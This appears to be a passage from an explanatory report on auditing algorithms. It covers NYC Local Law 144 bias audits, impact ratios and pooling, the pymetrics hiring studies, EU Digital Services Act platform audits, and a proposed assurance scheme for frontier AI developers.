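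Napolitano contrasts this with a case where outsiders checked the system. The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook in France without targeting either sex. Women made up 93% of the people who saw the adverts for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw the ones for mechanics. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that Facebook's system discriminated. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling, arguing that the system tries to reach the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. Meta was in effect proposing a different criterion. Under the draft standard, a provider would choose the criterion first, and the authorities could question it later.

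How the standards bodies work has also drawn criticism. On November 27, 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The process is also slow, taking an average of six years to produce a European standard. In October the Commission proposed cutting this to four years and clarifying when it can use "common specifications" if a standard isn't ready, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

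### Standards first or practice first?

Some argue that lawmakers should not require audits until such standards exist. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, did so in a letter opposing a California bill on AI auditors. It objected that auditors had no comprehensive standards and no strong rules on professional conduct. It wanted international bodies to write the standards, and noted that a joint committee of two such bodies, ISO and IEC, had already published more than 20 on AI. In the meantime it preferred impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. BSA's members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, so it has an interest in delaying outside audits.

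The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators with no such interest, raises a similar concern in *Auditing algorithms* (2022). It warns that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Without such standards, a company could choose an auditor with easy criteria and advertise the result as if it were comparable to other companies' results.

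The opposing view is that nobody can write good auditing standards without having done audits. Lam and colleagues drew their criteria partly from the New York law and partly from their own experience of testing systems. They would have had little reason to ask about default thresholds if they had never seen how companies set up hiring software.

The history of accounting supports this view. Parliament required British companies to appoint auditors in 1844, but the profession didn't set up a committee to write accounting standards until 1970. A takeover in 1967 helped to bring this about. The electrical company AEI, trying to fend off its rival GEC, forecast a profit of £10 million for the year. After GEC won, the accounts showed a loss of £4.5 million. The accountants attributed about £5 million of the difference to facts and the other £9.5 million to judgement. By then auditors had learned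 a great deal about how companies keep accounts, but investors had relied for more than a century on profits that another accountant might have calculated quite differently.

The two positions conflict less if one separates measuring from judging. *Gender Shades* needed no official standard to report error rates for four groups, because readers could see what the researchers had measured and draw their own conclusions. An auditor who certifies a product as "fair" asks readers to rely on a judgement whose basis they may not know. Requiring companies to publish several measures now, but allowing certificates only once criteria are agreed, would give standard-setters the experience they need without promising the public too much.

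More practice can show which records companies keep and which tests give unstable results, but it can't show whether missing good applicants is worse than recommending bad ones. Lam and colleagues also warn that companies may shape the standards to suit themselves, and an industry that has audited its products by one measure for years will have a strong interest in keeping it.

### How accounting settles the choice

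Accounting standards also depend on judgement, and the choice of measure can matter just as much. If the rules had required Silicon Valley Bank's parent company to value all its bonds at market prices, its shareholders' equity would have fallen almost to zero.

But the Financial Accounting Standards Board, not the bank or its auditor, wrote the rule that allowed the bank to use cost instead. It did so after public consultation, and the SEC recognises its standards for US companies. The International Accounting Standards Board has a similar role in many other countries. Other American banks with similar bonds had to follow the same rule, so investors could compare the banks.

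No body has similar authority to define "unbiased". The call-centre vendor can choose to report that its recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, while a competitor reports false negative rates. Either vendor's system could pass an audit that uses its own measure and fail one that uses the other's.

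## A bias audit required by law: New York City's rule on hiring tools

Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer in New York City may not use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor must compare how often each tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

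The city council passed the law before there was a settled definition of a bias audit. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, then the city's commissioner of consumer and worker protection, called it a "novel and, at the time, undefined concept." Her agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), had to define it. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the agency proposed rules in September 2022 and revised them twice, first in December, before adopting them in April 2023. Employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups commented on the drafts. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

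### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation. According to the definition that CIO Dive quotes, employers must also use the software to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The rules narrow that phrase to three situations:

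- The employer relies on the software's output and nothing else.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement.

The law covers a tool only if a computer also helped to choose the inputs or their weights. A points table that a manager drew up in a spreadsheet would therefore fall outside the law, even if recruiters followed it strictly.

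If the call-centre company were in New York, it would almost certainly need an audit, because its recruiters seldom look at anyone who scores below 70. Another company that buys the same program but tells its recruiters to read every application and give the score no more weight than experience doesn't need one. Its recruiters may still follow the score in practice, but an applicant can't see whether they do.

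According to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*, the law covers jobs at an office in the city at least part of the time, remote jobs associated with such an office, and employment agencies in the city. Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City's AEDT Law* (2023) adds that the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job. An employer can therefore use software to search a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply without having the software audited, although anyone the software misses also loses a chance at the job.

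### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out each group's selection rate and then its impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

The auditor makes this calculation for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. *Gender Shades* showed that separate results for each category can hide a larger disparity in a combination.

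The rules include a worked example with invented figures. Some of them are:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42% | 0.81 |

(The example contains a mistake. One table shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, and another shows 172 of 395. Only the second pair agrees with the totals for men and women, and it lowers the Hispanic impact ratio from 0.97 to 0.84.)

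Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can hide a large difference between groups among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200, with 130 from the first group and 70 from the second, applicants in the second group are little more than half as likely to get an interview as those in the first.

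The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has assessed real applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. The auditor must also report how many of the people assessed are of unknown sex or race. A group may be left out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

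An audit is valid for a year. The rules don't require a new one if the vendor retrains the program or the employer changes the threshold during that year. They also don't require the auditor to examine age or disability. Wright and colleagues prefer to call the exercise a "disparate impact audit" because it looks for only one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups.

### The four-fifths rule and the missing pass mark

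The impact ratio comes from guidelines on employee selection that US federal agencies issued in 1978. Under them, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts the group at a substantial disadvantage. The agencies meant this as a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can count if it is statistically significant and matters in practice, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. A low ratio also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer can try to show that the procedure is related to the job, as in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

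New York adopted the calculation but set no minimum ratio. In a second worked example in the DCWP rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has impact ratios of 0.58 for white applicants, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The rules give these figures without comment and would not prevent the employer from using the tool.

Some of the groups in that example are tiny. Only 12 of the applicants are Asian women, and three of them scored above the median. Four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, so a different score for one man could change that group's rate by 25 percentage points. The auditor doesn't have to tell readers how easily chance could produce the gaps between groups' rates.

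### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. The employer must leave it up for at least six months after last using the tool.

The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool. It can do this on its website, in the job advert, or by post or email. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by asking for a different selection process. Candidates can ask, but the law's rules don't require employers to provide one.

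Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* gives the penalties as $500 for a first violation and then $1,500 per day for each tool. At those rates, an employer that the city caught using one unaudited tool for a year could owe about $550,000.

### How pooling can hide a gap

Suppose the same vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
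|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| **Both jobs pooled** | 300 of 600 (50%) | 260 of 600 (43%) | 0.87 |

In job B, the software recommends Black applicants at little more than half the rate of white applicants. If it were equally likely to recommend both groups, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 20,000 times. But an auditor who pools the two jobs gets a ratio of 0.87, which is above 0.8. The more applicants job A attracts, the closer the pooled ratio gets to 1.

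Pooling jobs can also produce a gap when no individual job has one. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of applicants for one job and 30% for another, regardless of race. If 400 white and 100 Black people apply for the first job, and 100 white and 400 Black people apply for the second, the pooled rates are 54% for white applicants and 36% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, although the tool recommends both groups at the same rate within each job.

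The rules expressly allow an auditor to combine records from several employers, and don't require the auditor to analyze jobs separately. An employer may rely on a shared audit if it gave its own records to the auditor or has never used the tool. In one of the city's examples, an employer has three years of its own data, enough for a separate audit, and can use either its own results or the combined ones. If its own ratio is 0.60 and the combined ratio is 0.87, it can contribute its data and publish 0.87.

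Pooling is legitimate for a small firm that hires one bookkeeper a year, because it will never have enough applicants for a meaningful ratio. But that doesn't justify hiding the figures for jobs that attract thousands of people. The rules could require auditors to report separate figures for every job with enough applicants, as well as the pooled total.

### Two studies of pymetrics

Real data from the software company pymetrics show how much this matters. Its applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in a job from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the company's standard analysis a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

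Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model it built. In 2021, Wilson, Mislove and their co-authors published an audit that pymetrics had funded. They inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained all of them to avoid adverse impact. They audited the procedure for building models and did not track what happened to real applicants.

Another group did so five years later. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research, although the researchers promised to keep some company information confidential.

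They first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics' own researchers had done in an earlier study, and found no group with an impact ratio below 0.8. Then they analysed each position separately:

| | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
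| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

The researchers counted a position only if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because testing hundreds of positions will produce some large gaps by chance, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. That is about four of the 82 positions in the bottom row. Without the correction, they would have counted 136 positions.

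These positions received more than their share of applications. Black applicants submitted almost 40,000 applications, 26% of their total, to positions with adverse impact on Black people. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more of these applications. For Asian applicants, the figure was 29,320.

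Grouping the positions by type of work again hid most of the adverse impact. For example, Black applicants for computing and mathematical jobs had an overall ratio of 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although eight of the 48 positions had adverse impact on them.

Only about 40% of applicants in the study reported their race. The researchers expect that this made them undercount, because they had to leave out positions where too few applicants reported it, but people who report their race may also differ from those who don't. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country. The findings therefore can't show how many employers broke US law. That would also depend on whether the games helped predict success in the job, and the researchers had no data on this.

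The 2021 audit tested whether pymetrics's procedure held a model to the four-fifths rule during development, while the 2026 study tested whether the finished models met the rule among the people who applied for each position. Their findings can both be right, because applicants for a particular job may play the games differently from the people whose data pymetrics used to check the model.

The number of models matters too. The 2026 data covered 555 models, while the auditors in 2021 had inspected seven. Even if a tenth of all models had adverse impact on Black applicants when used, a random sample of seven would include none of those models nearly half the time.

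The later study shows that a client or job applicant would have been wrong to treat the auditors' result as evidence that pymetrics' recommendations met the four-fifths rule for every job, though it doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake. The company's own pooled figures were calculated correctly but were no better evidence of compliance for every job.

The 2026 study also measured how often applicants were recommended for none of the positions they applied for, a harm that impact ratios cannot detect. Applications to different employers were not always independent, because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. Both rates are higher than they would have been if each decision had been independent.

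Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But an applicant who chose among the kinds of position that similar people applied for would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

These data end before New York began enforcing its law. The same pooled calculation would have satisfied the city's rules, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled and separate results. They recommend that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact separately for each position.

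### Employers that published nothing

A more basic problem was that few companies published an audit at all. Fleischer-Black searched for them in the law's first months and found five.

For *Null Compliance*, students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, they spent no more than 30 minutes on each employer, about as much effort as a determined job applicant might make. The researchers checked the results and asked the employers to correct any errors. At the time, 267 of the employers had open jobs that the law could cover. Among those, the students found 14 audits (5%) and 12 notices (4%).

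Some of the 95% of employers may be ignoring the law, but others may use no such software, or may have decided that their recruiters don't rely on it enough for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Most of the audits that the students found had ratios above the four-fifths line, but this is weak evidence about hiring tools in general. An employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool, or tell its recruiters to give the score less weight and conclude that it no longer has to publish anything. The published audits are therefore likely to be the more favorable ones.

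### The state's audit of the city

Mayuga told the council in June 2025 that her department, which enforces the law, did not specialise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no extra resources for enforcement. The department had received few complaints and preferred to educate employers.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 on December 2, 2025. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective". City officials had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. City officials had not used their own workbook for such investigations or consulted the city's technology office.

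Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Their firm sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one company can have several. The result is more worrying because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, and so had visibly tried to comply. The comparison did not cover employers that had posted no audit.

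The state's auditors also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. According to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), the agency received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period.

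City officials replied that they saw no evidence of widespread violations. But two complaints in two years are poor evidence of compliance, because applicants usually learn about the software from the employer's notice. If an employer posts no notice, applicants have little reason to complain.

The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Enforcement therefore still depended on complaints, which had worked worse than any other part of the system.

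### Enforcement in 2026

The agency has since become much more aggressive. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run it. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), Levine told the council in May that the agency could employ 561 people, more than ever before, but only 409 were working there. He listed cases against businesses including delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a storage company and a car dealer, but did not mention Local Law 144 or any case about hiring software.

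Employers' lawyers expect this to change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, names algorithmic decisions as one of the agency's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. His agency has a new division for research and data analysis, which could help it check bias audits rather than only confirm that they exist.

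The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an office of AI oversight inside Levine's agency, with an online form for complaints. The office could recommend penalties but not impose them.

### A calculation without an opinion

Even if the law were perfectly enforced, the public would not learn whether a hiring tool is acceptable, because the law doesn't require the auditor to judge that. A financial auditor signs an opinion on the accounts, whereas a New York bias auditor only has to produce a set of rates and ratios, which the employer then publishes. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.33 doesn't have to issue anything like an adverse opinion.

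Accountants offer a similar service, called "agreed-upon procedures", which few people would call an audit. A client might ask an accountant to count the cash in a safe and compare it with the ledger. The accountant reports the two figures, draws no conclusion about the accounts, and leaves readers to decide what the result means.

There is a reasonable case for requiring only the calculation, without a pass mark. The competing measures of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, and a city agency with no expertise in discrimination was badly placed to choose a pass mark. A pass mark of 0.8 might also have encouraged employers to aim for 0.81 and investigate no further. Publishing the same figures for every tool at least allows comparisons.

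But the impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool works. A program that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group but would be useless to the employer. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that civil rights law is concerned with whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law. A New York auditor doesn't have to check this, and few applicants could determine it from a table of selection rates.

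The call-centre company could therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.6, keep its threshold at 70 and comply with Local Law 144. It would still be subject to federal, state and city discrimination law, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure against it. That gives the company a strong reason to prefer a pooled ratio, or to decide that its recruiters don't really rely on the score.

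## Assurance: what an auditor's opinion on an algorithm promises

A New York bias auditor reports a table of figures and gives no opinion on them. An auditor who does give an opinion offers readers assurance, meaning a degree of confidence that the auditor's conclusion is right. That conclusion may be about the system itself, or only about a claim the company has made about it.

### Checking a claim or measuring the system

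In a claim-based engagement, the auditee makes a statement and the auditor gives an opinion on whether it is right. Financial audits are claim-based because managers prepare the accounts. In a direct engagement, the auditee makes no statement, so the auditor measures the system against the criteria and reports the result.

These approaches can lead to very different conclusions about the same program. Suppose the call-centre company runs a larger trial and gets the same rates as before:

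| | Claim-based engagement | Direct engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **What the vendor states** | Recommended applicants from both groups are equally likely to do well | Nothing |
| **What the auditor checks** | Whether the records support that statement | Whether the program passes over good workers from the two groups at rates within five points of each other |
| **What the auditor finds** | 80% of those recommended from each group did well | It passes over 20% of good workers in group A and 40% in group B |
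| **Conclusion** | The vendor's statement is right in all material respects | The program does not meet the criterion |

A claim-based auditor would even give the vendor a clean opinion if it accurately stated that the program passes over good workers from group B twice as often. Anyone relying on such an opinion therefore has to read the claim first. The difference shrinks when a company claims to meet a detailed standard that somebody else wrote, because either kind of auditor then has to compare the system with that standard.

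Lam and colleagues defend letting the company run the tests itself. They argue that this is more efficient when the company has internal auditors, and that outside auditors might not judge the tests impartially if they had run them. They accept that testing by outside auditors may guard better against rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping seems the more serious danger, since nobody thinks a financial auditor is less independent for recounting the inventory.

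### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Of the laws on algorithms, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the audit most like a financial one. Article 37 of the act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay an independent auditor every year to judge whether it has met its duties under the act.

Several of those duties concern recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main parameters of these systems in plain language. Article 38 requires it to offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. Articles 34 and 35 require it to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content.

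The European Commission set the rules for auditors in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023. Much of the regulation comes from accountancy. The auditors of an algorithm must reach reasonable assurance, as financial auditors do on a company's accounts. Before testing, the auditors of an algorithm estimate the inherent, control and detection risks for each duty. Detection risk is a particular problem with a recommender system that treats every user differently and changes often, because an auditor may never see what some users see.

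The auditor tests the platform's internal controls and analyses its records for every duty. The auditor has to test the algorithm itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. These tests can include recalculating accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment and scraping the live service. An auditor who relies on a sample has to justify its size and how they drew it.

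The platform must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and test environments. The definition of a misstatement includes errors in the test environment, so it would cover a case where a platform gave its auditor a copy of the system that performed better than the live one, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less during official tests.

The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty, and these determine the overall opinion:

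| Conclusion | What it means | Effect on the overall opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied | Positive only if every conclusion is positive |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or comments on its benchmarks | Positive with comments, if there are no negative conclusions |
| Negative | The platform did not comply | Negative, even if this is the only failure |

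The last rule is stricter than its counterpart in accountancy, where an auditor can qualify an opinion because of a problem in one area. Some auditors have restored this distinction by labelling partial failures "negative – except for". An auditor who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance has to explain why.

Article 37 also requires auditors to be independent. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The regulation's examples of forbidden services include consulting on internal controls and moderating content. A firm that audits the platform's accounts can still carry out the Article 37 audit.

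If the overall opinion is anything but positive, the platform has a month to adopt an audit implementation report. This report sets out how the platform will follow the auditor's recommendations, or justifies not doing so and describes any alternative measures. For example, X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) responds to an audit report that its auditor had completed one month earlier. Platforms publish both documents, but nobody necessarily checks the platform's commitments straight away. The auditor's report that X (2025) published expressly gives no assurance on the accompanying implementation report.

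### One recommender duty, from criteria to remedy

The accounting firm EY audited Facebook in the first round, which ended in 2024. Its work on Article 38 shows how an auditor can catch one breach of a duty but miss a possible second one.

EY began by setting the audit criteria. According to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), it copied the wording of the law and added any definitions made by Meta, Facebook's owner. Elsewhere in the audit, for example, Meta had defined answering a complaint "without undue delay" as answering within 72 hours. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

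EY gathered its evidence largely by inspecting documents and features. Holznagel complains that EY's descriptions are too abstract to show which screens, settings or dummy accounts it tried. In its audit of YouTube, EY read the recommender system's documentation and code and checked that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published.

The auditors found that Facebook Dating, a matchmaking service inside the Facebook app, gave users no option to avoid recommendations based on their activity. This was one of five "except for" findings across Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta (2024). The company had already fixed the problem in February 2024, about six months after its duties under the act began.

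A missing option is easy to recognise from the text of the law. But campaigners had also complained that users who turned profiling off on Facebook and Instagram could find it on again later, which EY did not mention as a problem. Facebook passes if Article 38 requires only that an option exist, but it may fail if users must be able to make a choice that lasts. EY had not worked out which of these the article requires.

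In the YouTube report, which Holznagel quotes, EY also declined to give any assurance about how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. It explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel calls this a white flag, because such doubts are a reason to investigate.

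The limitation matters little for an opinion on Article 27, which requires only an accurate description. An accountant likewise doesn't promise that a business is sound. The limitation matters much more under Articles 34 and 35, which concern the risks that a platform's design creates. A reader could easily take a positive conclusion there to mean that the auditor had examined whether the recommender system was dangerous.

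### What the published rounds show

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results of the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Services with a published audit** | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
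| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| **Conclusions on individual duties** | | |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

(Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative opinions in 2024, presumably by including the two services without an overall opinion.)

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so most platforms fail overall even though they pass on most duties. Suppose a platform has 60 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently. Its chance of passing all of them is only about 1 in 40. Readers therefore learn very little from the overall opinion, and the useful information is in the separate conclusions.

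Those conclusions depend partly on how precise a duty is. In 2025, 43% of services got a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people promptly what the service had decided about a report of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. Only 5% got a negative conclusion on the basic duty to assess systemic risks, while 45% got comments and 18% got no conclusion. An auditor can check whether a service sent a message and what it contained, but there is no comparable test of whether a platform has assessed its effects on society thoroughly enough.

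The share of negative conclusions on the recommender duties in Articles 27 and 38 fell from between 13% and 25% to zero. KPMG still found that many platforms gave too little detail about how they weighted the parameters. Some of the overall improvement may also arise because KPMG's percentages for individual duties exclude cases where auditors reached no conclusion. X went from several negative conclusions to none after changing auditors, but its new auditor, BDO, still gave it a negative overall opinion because the Commission was investigating it in so many areas. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because of similar investigations.

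Platforms were still publishing the third round at the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The consultancy FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on its duty to protect children for a second year. Pornhub had refused to check ages across its site, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe alternatives, and FTI rejected the argument.

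### Withheld opinions

The sharpest dispute is over whether auditors should give conclusions on duties that the Commission is already investigating. The European Contact Group, which represents large audit firms, advises auditors to withhold them in many of these cases. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok withheld conclusions on the main systemic risk duties. They argued that the Commission might have important evidence they hadn't seen.

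Holznagel finds no basis for this in the act and points out that EY itself reported full cooperation from Meta. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

FTI, which audited X in the first round, gave its conclusions anyway. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected systemic risks. X's policy was to leave some borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. X counted this only as a safeguard, but FTI thought it should also have considered the risk of leaving the posts up. X declined to follow the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

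FTI's record also shows why other firms are cautious. FTI found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including the duty to give researchers access.

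But reasonable assurance has never meant certainty, and financial auditors sign opinions knowing a regulator may later disagree. If auditors withhold a conclusion whenever there is an investigation, readers will learn the least about the duties the regulator is most worried about.

Even published conclusions are hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* describes eight platforms that were all found to comply with a duty about disclosing paid content, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others. Critics and audit firms agree that the criteria are too vague. KPMG, for example, considers the rules on systemic risk subjective and says more guidance is needed. Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law themselves and accept that they will sometimes differ. Readers could then at least see where auditors disagree, which they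 can't when auditors merely copy out the statute.

### A proposal for frontier AI

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's additional duties begin at the end of December, so auditors will soon have to judge a service built on a large language model.

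The January 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* goes well beyond those duties. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
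| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

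The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. AAL-4 is more demanding than an ordinary financial audit, which can't rule out a skilful fraud. It would be harder to reach, because few outsiders can confirm what an AI company did during training.

When AI developers release a new model, they often publish a system card describing the model's abilities, the tests they ran and their safety measures. In the comparison with accounting, the card corresponds to a financial statement and the safety measures to internal controls.

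This works fairly well as a way of checking claims. The company's staff write the card, and outsiders who can't see the evidence rely on it. An auditor could check that a reported test took place by looking for it in the company's computing logs, and could check that the card leaves out no bad results by looking in the card for each test in the logs. Financial auditors work in the same two directions between the sales ledger and the delivery records.

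However, system cards have no equivalent of GAAP. A developer that never tests whether its model encourages self-harm can still publish a card that accurately reports every test it ran. An auditor who only verified the card would overlook the missing test, so the proposal also has auditors evaluate the company against laws, industry practice and its own safety policies.

The comparison between safety measures and internal controls is weaker. An auditor can test either by trying to bypass it, but they protect different things. A billing control protects the accuracy of the accounts. If it fails, the auditor can check more invoices and the company can correct the figures. A filter that blocks requests for help making a weapon protects people outside the company. If it fails, the card may still be accurate, and correcting the card wouldn't undo the harm. The filter also has to withstand anyone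 with an account, while a billing control mostly has to withstand the company's own staff.

### Systems that change after the opinion

A balance sheet describes a company's finances on a particular date, but people who rely on an opinion about a model want to know how the model behaves now. The developer may retrain it, or a customer may put it to a new use, the day after the auditor signs.

Delays in publication make this worse. The audit of YouTube that Google (2024) published covers August 28, 2023, to May 31, 2024. The deadline for publishing the first reports was November 28, 2024, so anyone who read it that day learned how YouTube had been six to fifteen months earlier.

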